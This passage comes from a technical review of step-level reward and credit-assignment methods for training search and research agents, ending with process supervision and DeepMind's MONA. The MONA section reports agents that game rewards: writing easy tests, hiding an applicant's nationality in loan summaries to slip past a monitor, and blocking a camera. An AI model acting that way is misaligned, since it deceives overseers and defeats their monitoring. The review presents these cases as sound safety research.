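A trainer can use a transcript as a set of single-step exercises instead of having the model copy all of it. SWiRL, a 2025 method by Goldie and colleagues, trains on transcripts cut off at a certain step, which Li, Chen and colleagues call rollout prefixes. A synthetic transcript with three searches and an answer gives four prefixes, starting with the question alone, and the model writes only the next step after each. The trainer can score that step without running the rest of the attempt, so a good query doesn't lose credit because of a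 later misreading. But the trainer needs a way to judge a single step, which raises the difficulties described in earlier sections. The prefixes also cover only situations in the recorded attempts, so exposure bias remains.

### SSPO: a better-informed copy of the learner

On-policy distillation deals with exposure bias directly. The learner, or student, makes its own attempts, and a teacher model reads them and compares its own probability for each token with the student's:

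$$D = \log\frac{\pi_T(\text{token})}{\pi_S(\text{token})}.$$

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the score is −0.69, and training makes the word less likely. As in SFT, the student gets feedback on every word, but in situations it reaches itself.

The teacher in SSPO is a copy of the student that also receives snippets of supporting evidence, the student's wrong answer, and an instruction not to answer directly from the snippets. Wu, Kuang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 collect these snippets, called "evidence anchors", for about 6,000 questions, an average of 5.24 per question.

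The student shouldn't simply imitate this copy, because the copy hardly needs to search. On 50 training questions, the agent that had finished the imitation stage was right 46% of the time and took 17.7 turns on average. Given the anchors, it was right 82% of the time and took 3.5 turns. Given the answer as well, it was right 96% of the time and took 2.4 turns. A student that doesn't have the anchors would stop searching too soon if it imitated this behaviour.

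SSPO therefore uses the copy only to change the size of the update for each step of a failed attempt, never its direction. If the attempt's advantage is negative, SSPO multiplies it at each step by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{P_S}{P_T},\ 1+\epsilon\right),$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the copy give to the whole step, and $\epsilon$ sets the limit on any increase. If the advantage is −0.58 and the copy finds a step twice as likely as the student did, the step's advantage shrinks to −0.29.

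In practice the weight may tend to be either near zero or at its limit, because each probability is a product over all the tokens in the step. If the copy assigns each of 200 tokens a 2% higher probability, the ratio is about 1 to 52 and the penalty nearly vanishes, while a 2% lower probability for each token pushes the weight to its limit.

Wu, Kuang and colleagues compared the variants after 50 training steps on a subset of BrowseComp.

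| Training | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final answer only | 12.8% | 36.1 |
| Imitating the informed copy directly | 11.8% | 30.9 |
| Copy sets a weight for each token | 11.8% | 35.5 |
| Copy sets a weight for each step (SSPO) | 14.5% | 37.5 |

Direct imitation shortened the searches, as expected, and scored below GRPO. SSPO scored 12.4% without the anchors, so giving the copy only the information that the answer was wrong didn't help. It scored 14.0% with the anchors but without the wrong answer. These are small differences on a hard test, but they fit the explanation that the evidence is the useful information.

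The reduced penalties usually went to steps with one narrow query, such as a search for a single person's employer and field, and the larger ones to steps that sent several broad queries at once. Wu, Kuang and colleagues conclude that SSPO encourages focused searching, but step length could explain part of the pattern. The student generated the tokens, so on average the copy assigns them a slightly lower probability than the student did, and these differences add up to a larger penalty over a longer step.

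### Information gain as a correction to the teacher

Li, Feng and colleagues use a separate, stronger teacher, an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images, to train students of 2 and 4 billion parameters. They point out that the teacher scores a query before the search engine returns any results. In one case, the student correctly identified the Towada Art Center and searched in Japanese for its free admission. The teacher preferred a different query, so the student's query scored −1.54, but it found the needed evidence while the teacher's found nothing useful.

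To find out how common this is, they collected 300 attempts by the smaller student and measured each search's information gain, which is how much its results raised the teacher's probability of the reference answer. The teacher's score and the information gain had opposite signs for 43.7% of the queries, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so the teacher's preferences barely predicted which queries would work. The first search also accounted for 51.1% of the total change in the teacher's confidence but only 18.0% of the student's tokens, while the final response used 47.6%. Distillation that averages over tokens, like SFT, therefore gives most of its weight to the parts of an attempt that add the least information.

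IG-OPD makes two corrections. It gives each turn a nearly equal share of the training signal, whatever its length, with slightly more for turns that changed the teacher's confidence most. It also adds the information gain from each search to the score of the query that produced it, divided among the query's tokens. Suppose a search raises the teacher's probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.5. The gain is the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.1, or about 1.6. At full strength the method multiplies this by 10, which adds about 0.8 to the score of each token in a 20-token query. A token that the teacher had scored at −0.3 would end at about +0.5, before the turn weighting.

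Starting from the same imitation-trained students, IG-OPD averaged 49.4% with the smaller student and 55.0% with the larger, compared with 46.0% and 53.3% for ordinary distillation. IGPO, which rewards information gain without using a teacher, reached 46.0% and 53.0%. By step 40 of training, 39.1% of attempts under IG-OPD found the needed evidence, compared with 34.1% under ordinary distillation, with almost the same number of searches. Each training step of IG-OPD took about 12% longer than one of ordinary distillation.

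Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the evidence. On MMSearch, one of the six test sets, the smaller student gained 6.3 points over ordinary distillation. Weighting all turns equally added 2.6 points, adjusting the turn weights by information gain added 1.7, and correcting the query scores added 2.0.

The correction can also discourage searching. Early in training, the student's weak queries mostly had negative gains. Applying the correction at full strength from the start therefore cut the average attempt from 6.06 turns to 5.29 within 40 steps. Li, Feng and colleagues raise its strength gradually, which kept the average at 5.78. Information gain is also less reliable later in an attempt. A positive gain was followed by a correct answer 87.5% of the time on the first search, but only 54.3% of the time on later searches.

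### Whether the learner can pass its teacher

The usual argument for rewards is that a learner can't outperform an expert it only copies. The experiment by Li, Feng and colleagues gives this some support. Their teacher averaged 56.1%, and the 4-billion-parameter student trained by ordinary distillation trailed it on all six sets. When trained with IG-OPD, the student beat the teacher on two sets, by 2.4 points on MMSearch and 1.0 on BrowseComp-VL. The information gain depends on the reference answer, which gave the student information that the teacher's preferences didn't contain.

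But training with a reward doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform its teacher. The same student trained with GRPO also trailed the teacher on all six sets. It was half the teacher's size and trained on only about 4,000 questions after the imitation stage, so longer training might have improved its results. Reinforcement learning can lead to a better way of searching only if the agent sometimes tries it and succeeds.

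Imitation can also be more selective than the loss at the start of this section. ABSeeker gives the steps of a demonstration different weights, which would help with wasted searches in otherwise good transcripts but not with questions the expert couldn't solve. Imitation is also often cheaper for a small team, which can buy transcripts from a stronger commercial model for less than it would spend running thousands of searches during training. A developer whose model is already the strongest available must instead rely on human demonstrations, rewards or the model's own successful transcripts.

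## How can credit be assigned over long research on the open web?

Most of the step rewards described so far come from experiments on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, with questions that take a few searches each. A research agent on the live web may take a hundred steps on one question, with no labelled evidence. Each extra search may cost money, and two attempts at the same question may share few states. These conditions make evidence coverage, Tree-GRPO, ASCT and GiGPO hard to use.

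Developers usually generate the hard questions they train agents on, so they know which facts lead to each answer. Several teams in 2026 used this knowledge to work backward from the result and credit the steps that produced it.

### Long attempts with few useful steps

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that averages 23 reasoning steps and visits over 200 web addresses per task. Some training questions take much longer. In *ABSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on 1,000 questions, 800 of which had taken at least 100 turns each. Eight new attempts at each of those 800 questions would take at least 640,000 turns if they were as long.

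Success is also rare. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from a 4-billion-parameter agent that had learned by imitation and answered 5.7% of BrowseComp questions correctly. If its training questions were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail on about 63% of them, and GRPO would learn nothing from those questions. Developers avoid some of these failures by training on easier questions.

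In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked each step of their agent's attempts against the facts behind the question. In correct attempts, 83.5% of steps found none of these facts, while in wrong attempts, 7.0% of steps found at least one.

The facts are a by-product of building the questions, which is done by linking entities and obscuring their names. One of Luo and colleagues' questions concerns a European tour that ended in the year a film about a US president came out, and asks for the journal that published a certain article on African literature. Software lists seven facts behind the question, such as that the Carpe Diem Tour ended in 2012 and that the film *Lincoln* came out that year.

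An agent needn't find all of these facts to answer correctly. Luo and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 320 questions, and the median correct attempt had found only 42% of the listed facts, compared with 26% for the median wrong attempt. An agent could probably find the journal by searching for the article directly, without identifying the tour. The listed facts are one route to the answer, so a reward based on them may undervalue a shorter route.

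### C-GRPO: a bonus for a complete chain of citations

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, check an agent's final response without scoring its individual steps. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts with the hidden names left blank. The Burma question would give three: X ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174, Y was X's father, and Y belonged to dynasty Z. After each attempt, a judge model checks three things:

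1. The response must name the hidden entities in the fact.
2. The pages that the response cites must support the fact with those names filled in.
3. The fact must connect to the answer through other supported facts.

The attempt in the opening section found pages for the first and third facts but not for the second. The third fact mentions the dynasty, so it counts. The first fact connects to the dynasty only through the missing fact about the father, so it doesn't count. If the response cited both pages, its score would be 1/3.

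C-GRPO divides this score by the best score in the group and adds it to the outcome reward:

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{answer}}\,\hat{R}_{\text{citations}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If another correct attempt supports all three facts, it gets a reward of 1, and the attempt above gets 0.8. A wrong answer gets 0 however good its citations, so C-GRPO can give eight correct attempts different rewards, but not eight wrong ones. As in ordinary GRPO, every step in an attempt gets the same advantage.

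After an imitation stage, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 synthetic questions, with transcripts of up to 64,000 tokens. With the same limit in testing, C-GRPO beat GRPO on BrowseComp by 1.0 point with the smaller model (13.9% against 12.9%) and 1.9 points with the larger one (17.9% against 16.0%). With twice the limit, its lead grew to 2.8 points (17.5% against 14.7%) and 5.9 points (24.8% against 18.9%).

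Part of the larger gain comes from a weakness in the final-answer agent. At the higher limit, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 20.5% after imitation alone, so training on final answers had made it slightly worse at that limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute their gains to C-GRPO discouraging shortcuts and encouraging the agent to verify what it finds.

C-GRPO needs only the question's text, because the judge doesn't compare the names with a reference list. But it depends on questions that state all their conditions, as synthetic ones do.

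### STAMP: credit for the search that found the page

STAMP starts from a similar check of citations and then works out which step deserves the credit. It needs a graph of the entities and relations behind each question, which Xu and colleagues build along with the questions. After an attempt ends, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-5.1 decides which of the hidden entities and relations the cited pages support. A relation counts only if the pages also support the hidden entities it links.
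2. Each supported entity or relation is worth 0.03, which its supporting pages share equally.
3. Each page passes its credit to the step that first brought up its address. Later visits to the page earn nothing.
4. A step's credit $c$ is the sum of these amounts, up to a maximum of 0.10.
5. If the attempt's advantage $A$ is positive, the step's advantage becomes $A(1+c)$. If it is negative, it becomes $A(1-c)$.

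Suppose the agent makes three searches on the Burma question. The first returns a page on Naratheinkha and a page on Narathu. The second, on Burma's old capitals, returns nothing useful. The third returns a page on the royal family that names Narathu as Naratheinkha's father. The agent answers "Pagan dynasty" and cites all three useful pages.

| Entity or relation | Supporting pages | Credit to search 1 | Credit to search 3 |
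|---|---|---|---|
| Naratheinkha | Naratheinkha, royal family | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Narathu | Narathu, royal family | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Pagan dynasty | Narathu | 0.03 | 0 |
| Naratheinkha ruled Burma 1171–1174 | Naratheinkha | 0.03 | 0 |
| Narathu was Naratheinkha's father | Royal family | 0 | 0.03 |
| Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty | Narathu | 0.03 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.12, cut to 0.10 | 0.06 |

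If this is the only correct attempt out of eight, its advantage is +2.65. The first search then gets +2.91 and the third +2.80, while the useless second search and the answer stay at +2.65.

If the agent cites the same pages but names the wrong dynasty, and one of the other seven attempts is correct, the attempt's advantage is −0.38. The judge requires the response to identify an entity correctly, so the searches get no credit for the Pagan dynasty or its relation to Narathu. Each useful search keeps a credit of 0.06, and its advantage becomes −0.36. Training still discourages both searches, but slightly less than the rest of the attempt.

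STAMP's step credit can change the size of an update by at most 10% and cannot change its direction, which limits the harm from a mistaken judge. It also cannot reverse the penalty for a failed attempt, so even a perfect search in that attempt becomes less likely. By contrast, the query-level credit that Huang and colleagues used on Wikipedia could turn a penalty into a strong reward. STAMP also has no effect when all eight attempts fail, because it multiplies an advantage of zero.

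STAMP deliberately credits the search that first shows a page, not the step that opens it. Xu and colleagues argue that finding the right query is the main difficulty, since many queries bring up no supporting page at all. But choosing which of ten results to open is also a skill, and STAMP gives it no extra credit. A page that led the agent to the right source also earns no credit if the agent didn't cite that page.

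With a 30-billion-parameter model, STAMP raised GRPO's score from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and from 70% to 73% on the xbench-DeepSearch research tasks. The xbench gain is only a few questions, since the set has fewer than 200, according to Moonshot AI. On BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the difference between two agents at this level has a standard error of about 1.6 points if their results are independent, so the 2.0-point gain could be partly luck.

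The sensitivity tests give another reason for caution. STAMP turns into GRPO as the credit per item shrinks towards zero, so a value of 0.01 should score between GRPO's 18.9% and the 20.9% that Xu and colleagues got with 0.03, but it scored 17.8%. Halving the cap to 0.05 gave 17.9%, and raising it to 0.15 gave 16.3%. Either the method works only in a narrow range of settings or the scores vary by a point or more from run to run.

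The quality of the check also matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with word matching, the BrowseComp score fell to 15.6%, well below GRPO's. People who reviewed 200 attempts agreed with the judge on 96% of entities and 97% of relations.

### EG-GRPO: comparing agents that know the same facts

EG-GRPO also credits the step that first finds a fact, but it adds this credit to the answer's advantage instead of multiplying the two. It uses the list of facts from which the question was built and ignores how they depend on one another. A judge finds the earliest passage that supports each fact, and a step's reward is the share of the facts it was first to find. On the Burma question, a first search that found two of the three facts would earn 2/3.

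Each step then gets a return, which is its own reward plus later ones discounted by 5% per step. Luo and colleagues compare that return with those of other steps taken when the agent knew exactly the same facts. If there are too few such steps, they use steps taken when the agent knew the same number of facts, and if there are still too few, all steps on the question. This gives an advantage $A^S$ for the step, and the total is

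$$A = A^T + 0.5\,\operatorname{clip}(A^S, -5, 5),$$

where $A^T$ is the usual advantage for the answer and the clip limits $A^S$ to between −5 and 5.

Unlike STAMP, EG-GRPO can reverse the sign of a step's advantage. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38 and one of its searches scores two standard deviations above comparable steps, that search's advantage becomes +0.62. EG-GRPO can also learn from a group in which every answer is wrong.

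On BrowseComp, EG-GRPO scored 8.0% against GRPO's 6.7% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 11.1% against 10.3% with a 30-billion-parameter model. It gained more on other benchmarks, including 11.1 points on GAIA with the smaller model. Over five benchmarks, the average gain was 5.0 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. During training, the GRPO agent's number of tool calls fell sharply, while the EG-GRPO agent's fell more slowly and the share of facts it found kept rising.

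Most of the gain over GRPO seems to come from rewarding new facts rather than from comparing agents with the same knowledge. When Luo and colleagues instead compared each step with all the others on the question, the smaller model averaged 31.6% over the five benchmarks, against 32.3% for the full method and 27.3% for GRPO. Qwen-Flash both judged the evidence and graded the test answers. People checked its evidence judgements on only ten attempts, where it judged 91% of 67 facts correctly.

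### SAPO: distance from the answer

*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores the entities an agent finds by how close they are to the answer in the question's graph. An entity $d$ links from the answer scores $2^{-d}$. On the Burma question, the Pagan dynasty scores 1, Narathu 0.5 and Naratheinkha 0.25. The agent receives this score as a reward when an entity first appears in its search results, and again when it first mentions the entity in its reasoning. The second reward is meant to encourage the agent to use evidence as well as find it.

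Their training method, SAPO, compares each step's score with the average for the same attempt and limits the result $A_g$ to between −1 and 1. The step's advantage is

$$A = A_o + 0.5\,|A_o|\,A_g,$$

where $A_o$ is the advantage for the answer. A step in a successful attempt with an advantage of +2.65 can end anywhere between +1.32 and +3.97. As in STAMP, the sign never changes and tied groups teach nothing, but the adjustment is up to five times as large. SAPO also takes credit away from below-average steps in successful attempts, whereas STAMP leaves such steps alone.

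Distance is a rough measure of progress, because a search that happens to bring up the right dynasty's name earns the most reward even if the agent doesn't yet know which king to look for. The method also needs a good graph. When Liu and colleagues deleted 10% of the graph nodes, an 8-billion-parameter agent's score on BrowseComp-ZH fell from 22.2% to 19.4%, just below GRPO's 19.7%. They state that SAPO doesn't directly apply to open-ended questions, which have no answer to measure distance from.

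SAPO raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp score only slightly, from GRPO's 4.3% to 4.9%. For the 30-billion-parameter agent, Liu and colleagues report a rise from 14.9% to 42.8% with transcripts of up to 128,000 tokens, the largest gain of any method here. At 64,000 tokens, the limit used in training, GRPO scored 34.2% and SAPO 37.3%. Most of the gain at 128,000 tokens therefore comes from the sharp drop in GRPO's score at that length, and SAPO's advantage under the training conditions was about three points. Each result comes from a single run. SAPO may make agents more stable over long transcripts, as C-GRPO seemed to, but one collapsed baseline can't establish this.

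SAPO added only about 1% to the time per training step. Liu and colleagues estimate that Tree-GRPO would take 160 times as long as GRPO, but they assume that the agent expands every branch at every step. Ji and colleagues branched at a few random points and used the same budget as GRPO.

### ABSeeker: working backwards from the answer

STAMP, EG-GRPO and SAPO all use records from the construction of synthetic questions, but Lu and colleagues need only a question and its verified answer. They give both to a language model with web access, which searches for the intermediate facts, or clues, that connect them. This is easier than answering the question, because the model already has the answer.

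In one example, the question has four conditions and the answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. The model recovers six clues, including that L'Oréal bought the brand and that L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, graduated in 1904.

A judge then scores each step of an attempt against the clues. Every step starts at 1.0, and the judge makes these adjustments:

| What happens in the step | Change |
|---|---|
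| The agent finds or verifies a clue | +0.8 |
| It correctly rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| It wrongly dismisses a clue | −0.8 |
| It submits the right answer | +1.0 |
| It submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

The software limits each score to between 0 and 2. In one failed attempt at the CeraVe question, the agent scored 1.8 for linking ceramides to the brand at step 22 and 2.0 for verifying two clues at step 35. It then scored 0.2 for abandoning CeraVe for a wrong candidate at step 56 and 0.0 for submitting a wrong answer at step 64.

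Lu and colleagues used the scores in both stages of training. In the imitation stage, the agent learned from 5,500 correct and 3,000 failed attempts, with each step weighted by its score. A neutral step had a weight of 1, while the step that linked ceramides to CeraVe would have a weight of 1.66 and the step that abandoned the brand would have 0.34. Nearly 10% of the steps in the failed attempts, which most developers discard, had above-neutral scores.

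In ABSeeker's reinforcement-learning stage, the step scores replace the outcome reward. Each step gets credit for its own score and for later ones, but the weight of a later score falls to a quarter with each step of distance. For a step taken five steps before the end, the final answer has a weight of about 0.001. ABSeeker is therefore the furthest of these methods from a final-answer reward, and it relies almost entirely on the judge for the early and middle parts of an attempt.

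ABSeeker's judge can reward verifying a clue as well as finding it, and its scoring rules don't stop an agent from earning 0.8 repeatedly by checking the same clue. STAMP and EG-GRPO prevent this by rewarding only the first discovery of a clue. ABSeeker's agent made longer searches than the GRPO agent during training. Lu and colleagues see this as better exploration, and the agent's higher accuracy supports that view, but they report no human check of the step scores, so some of the extra length may be padding.

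They tested a 4-billion-parameter model, averaging three evaluations of each agent:

| Stage | Standard training | With step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, BrowseComp | 28.5% | 30.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, BrowseComp | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, BrowseComp-ZH | 36.3% | 39.1% |

Both versions of reinforcement learning started from the agent that had imitated weighted steps, so the 3.8-point gain on BrowseComp comes from the second stage alone. Lu and colleagues got a larger gain outside training by letting the agent clear its transcript up to five times during a search, which raised its BrowseComp score from 37.3% to 55.3%.

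*Self-Credit* (2026) describes a way to assign credit without clues or a graph. The agent writes summaries of its own work to save space, and the training method uses summaries from successful and failed attempts to reweight the advantages. One of its benchmarks, BrowseComp-Plus, uses a fixed set of documents in place of the live web, so search results stay the same between experiments.

### The same methods in other teams' hands

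Four of these teams trained the same 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and tested it on BrowseComp with a limit of 128,000 tokens. Some also ran each other's methods. Each column of the table gives one paper's results.

| Training | *Chaining the Evidence* | *STAMP* | *EG-GRPO* | *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20.5% | 11.1% | 9.3% | 13.9% |
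| GRPO | 18.9% | 18.9% | 10.3% | 14.9% |
| GiGPO | | | 10.5% | |
| C-GRPO | 24.8% | 18.3% | 10.4% | |
| STAMP | | 20.9% | 10.8% | |
| EG-GRPO | | | 11.1% | |
| SAPO | | | | 42.8% |

C-GRPO beat GRPO by 5.9 points in its own paper and by 0.1 in the EG-GRPO paper, but scored 0.6 points below GRPO in the STAMP paper. STAMP's gain fell from 2.0 points to 0.5 when Luo and colleagues ran it. Teams have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these reruns may understate what C-GRPO and STAMP can do. But a developer who adopted either method would be in a similar position to the teams that reran it.

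The step methods do slightly better than GRPO almost everywhere, which is some evidence that the idea works. The gains are larger on BrowseComp-ZH, where STAMP improved by 1.7 points and EG-GRPO by 3.7 in Luo and colleagues' runs with the 30-billion-parameter model.

Giving partial credit to whole attempts worked less well. E-GRPO, an earlier method, rewards wrong attempts for the share of hidden entities they found. On BrowseComp, it scored below GRPO in both papers that tested it, by 3.0 points with the 30-billion-parameter model in the STAMP paper and by 0.4 points in *Chaining the Evidence*. When Xu and colleagues added STAMP's step credit to E-GRPO, its score rose from 15.9% to 17.0%, still below GRPO alone.

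The differences between columns are larger than most differences between methods. The teams used different training questions, demonstrations, search tools and judges. On the open web, the search tool can greatly affect scores. WebExplorer-8B has a published BrowseComp score of 15.2%, but it scored 2.9% when Liu and colleagues tested it with their own search engine and half the transcript length. Scores from different papers therefore can't show which of these methods is best.

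### What developers say they reward

Companies that offer research agents to the public have published much less about their rewards. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* describes end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) adds that some tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with rubrics. A reasoning model graded the agent's responses against the answers or rubrics.

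OpenAI's system card doesn't mention any reward for individual searches when it describes training. It also gives no examples of the rubrics, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them covered how the agent searched or only what its report contained.

Moonshot AI gives more detail about Kimi-Researcher. It trained the agent mainly with REINFORCE and used outcome rewards because they provide a constant preference while the training environment changes. It also adjusts the reward for each step of a correct attempt. If the attempt has $T$ steps and earns $r$, step $i$ gets

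$$r\,\gamma^{T-i},$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Moonshot AI doesn't publish its value. If it were 0.98, the opening search would earn 0.68 in a correct 20-step attempt and 0.37 in a correct 50-step one. This encourages efficient searching, but it depends only on a step's position, so a wasted step just before the answer earns more than the search that found the key evidence.

During this training, the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%. A final-answer reward can therefore improve an agent that takes dozens of steps, at least when the starting model is strong. Moonshot AI reports no comparison with evidence-based step rewards, which might have helped further.

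Moonshot AI's later model can split a task among several copies of itself that work in parallel. This makes credit harder to assign, because the coordinator or any of the helpers may have caused a wrong answer. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that the company avoids the problem by freezing the helpers during this training and updating only the coordinator.

Lu and colleagues describe two other systems second-hand. They list Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's research agent, among those trained mainly on the results of whole attempts. They describe MindDR, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, as getting step credit based on intermediate entities. Employees of Baidu, Ant Group and Li Auto co-wrote the papers on STAMP, EG-GRPO and SAPO, respectively, but those papers describe experiments, not the training of a product.

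## Can sound method be rewarded when the conclusion cannot be checked?

Almost every reward in the last few sections depends on a known answer or on the facts from which someone built the question. But people also want research agents to work on questions that nobody has answered, such as how a vaccine will affect people's health in 30 years. WebGPT and GopherCite used human ratings, but a rater can't tell whether the answer to an open question is true, though they can still assess how the agent worked.

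### The case for supervising the process

In the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, argue for training AI systems on steps that people understand and endorse. They point out that people already trust many conclusions because of the reasoning behind them. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the sediment around them, and date the sediment from traces of the earth's past magnetic field in its minerals. Experts can check each of these inferences even though nobody can look up the true date.

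Ought's example for research is whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A sound review might go like this:

1. Pin down the question, including the kind of supplement and the benefit the person hopes for.
2. Search for candidate studies.
3. Keep a study only if it addresses the question, covers similar people, is a randomised trial or combines several, and has no glaring flaws.
4. Summarise the remaining studies, or relax the question and search again if none remain.

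A trainer could collect demonstrations or ratings for each step separately. A person can judge whether a study of a supplement was randomised even if nobody knows whether the supplement will help.

Ought gives two reasons to reward the process instead of the outcome. First, outcome data for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research is expensive or impossible to collect. Second, Ought expects any sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes to eventually hack its reward. If the outcome is not rewarded, the system gains nothing by manipulating it.

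### Objections

Rewarding approved steps works only as well as evaluators can judge them. Training will discourage lines of inquiry whose promise evaluators miss and encourage flawed arguments that they find convincing. Ought proposes giving supervisors AI tools and splitting the work into pieces small enough to judge. This suits tasks that divide cleanly, such as screening studies, but it is less clear how to divide the choice of what to investigate.

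Sound steps can also lead to a wrong conclusion. If each of ten steps is 95% likely to be right, and errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are right. Even when every step is right, the conclusion can be wrong. An agent could review every published trial of a supplement correctly and still overrate it, because researchers never published the trials that found no effect. A better process would include a search for unpublished trials, but someone has to think of that first. People often learn which checks matter from conclusions that later proved wrong, so process supervision still depends indirectly on outcomes.

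Outcome training may also produce more capable systems. Ought concedes that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any one metric, and that end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on Ought's essay doubts that developers would resist the pressure to optimise for the outcome. Another, on the LessWrong copy, suggests that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome than to improve complicated processes.

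If a question's answer cannot be checked, there is no outcome to optimise during training. The alternative to process supervision is then to train on the outcomes of other questions and hope that the skill carries over. This argument is weaker when there is a tempting proxy, such as a rating of the finished report, because developers may train on that instead.

### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

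A Google DeepMind team turned the idea into an algorithm, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for everything that follows it. At step $i$ of $T$, the agent learns to maximise

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right],$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$ and $\gamma$ is the discount. MONA removes the sum and replaces it with an overseer's judgement:

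$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

On the Burma question, an overseer might approve of a search for Naratheinkha's father because it should supply the missing link. The search would get the same reward whether the final answer was right or wrong. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

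MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how far back they credited earlier actions for those rewards.

| Environment | Available shortcut | Ordinary training | MONA |
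|---|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a program, then the program | Write correct but easy tests | High reward, poor programs | Lower reward, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Learned to hide it | Did not use nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in a small grid while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Learned to block the camera | Pushed in one box |

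The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a toy problem without a language model. In the programming task, another model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests covered the problem. Farquhar and colleagues measured the programs' true quality with separate tests that did not affect the reward. MONA's advantage on these tests shows that the model trained with it learned to program better while receiving less reward.

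In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent stopped triggering the monitor but began to describe identical finances differently depending on nationality. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

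The monitor rewarded steps that looked good, but adding that reward to an outcome reward produced a disguised shortcut. This result is relevant to the step rewards in earlier sections because most of the search methods also combine a step reward with credit passed back from the final answer.

### What MONA costs

The MONA agent's score in the loan task stayed near the 70% ceiling, while the ordinary agent exceeded it by using nationality, which the designers didn't want. The experiments did not measure how often MONA would miss a *good* strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer relying on human foresight would probably have discouraged it.

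Approval doesn't necessarily limit the agent to the overseer's skill. Suppose the approval for each action equals the result an expert would get by taking over after that action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises this approval plus the immediate reward does at least as well as the expert. At each step, it can pick the action with the best prospects, which may not be the one the expert would have chosen. The proof requires accurate estimates of those prospects, which are hard to get in open research.

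Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more informative kind of approval, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task after each loan summary and the result served as the approval. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. VinePPO and ASCT get their step scores in a similar way, so MONA's protection would not extend to them. MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as the approval reflects real outcomes more accurately.

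MONA also does not prevent shortcuts within a single step, such as a program that looks up the tests' expected outputs or an argument that misleads the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the grid environment with approval from trained models. In the original published data, agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while MONA agents did it as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a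 million in the original experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence about learned approval, because an agent that can barely do the task is also unlikely to find the shortcut.

### Three sources of reward for open questions

MONA specifies how to use a judgement of a step but not how to get a good one. Developers of research agents have three main ways to get one.

| Route | What training needs | What would show that it works |
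|---|---|---|
| Judge the method against written norms | Criteria and a judge | Attempts that score higher on method reach the right conclusion more often, on questions whose answers the judge didn't have |
| Train on checkable questions and rely on transfer | Questions with known answers | Training on one kind of question improves conclusions on a different, more open kind |
| Wait for a replication or a later outcome | Time and a record of each agent's conclusions | Training on outcomes so far improves conclusions about those still to come |

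### Judging the method against written norms

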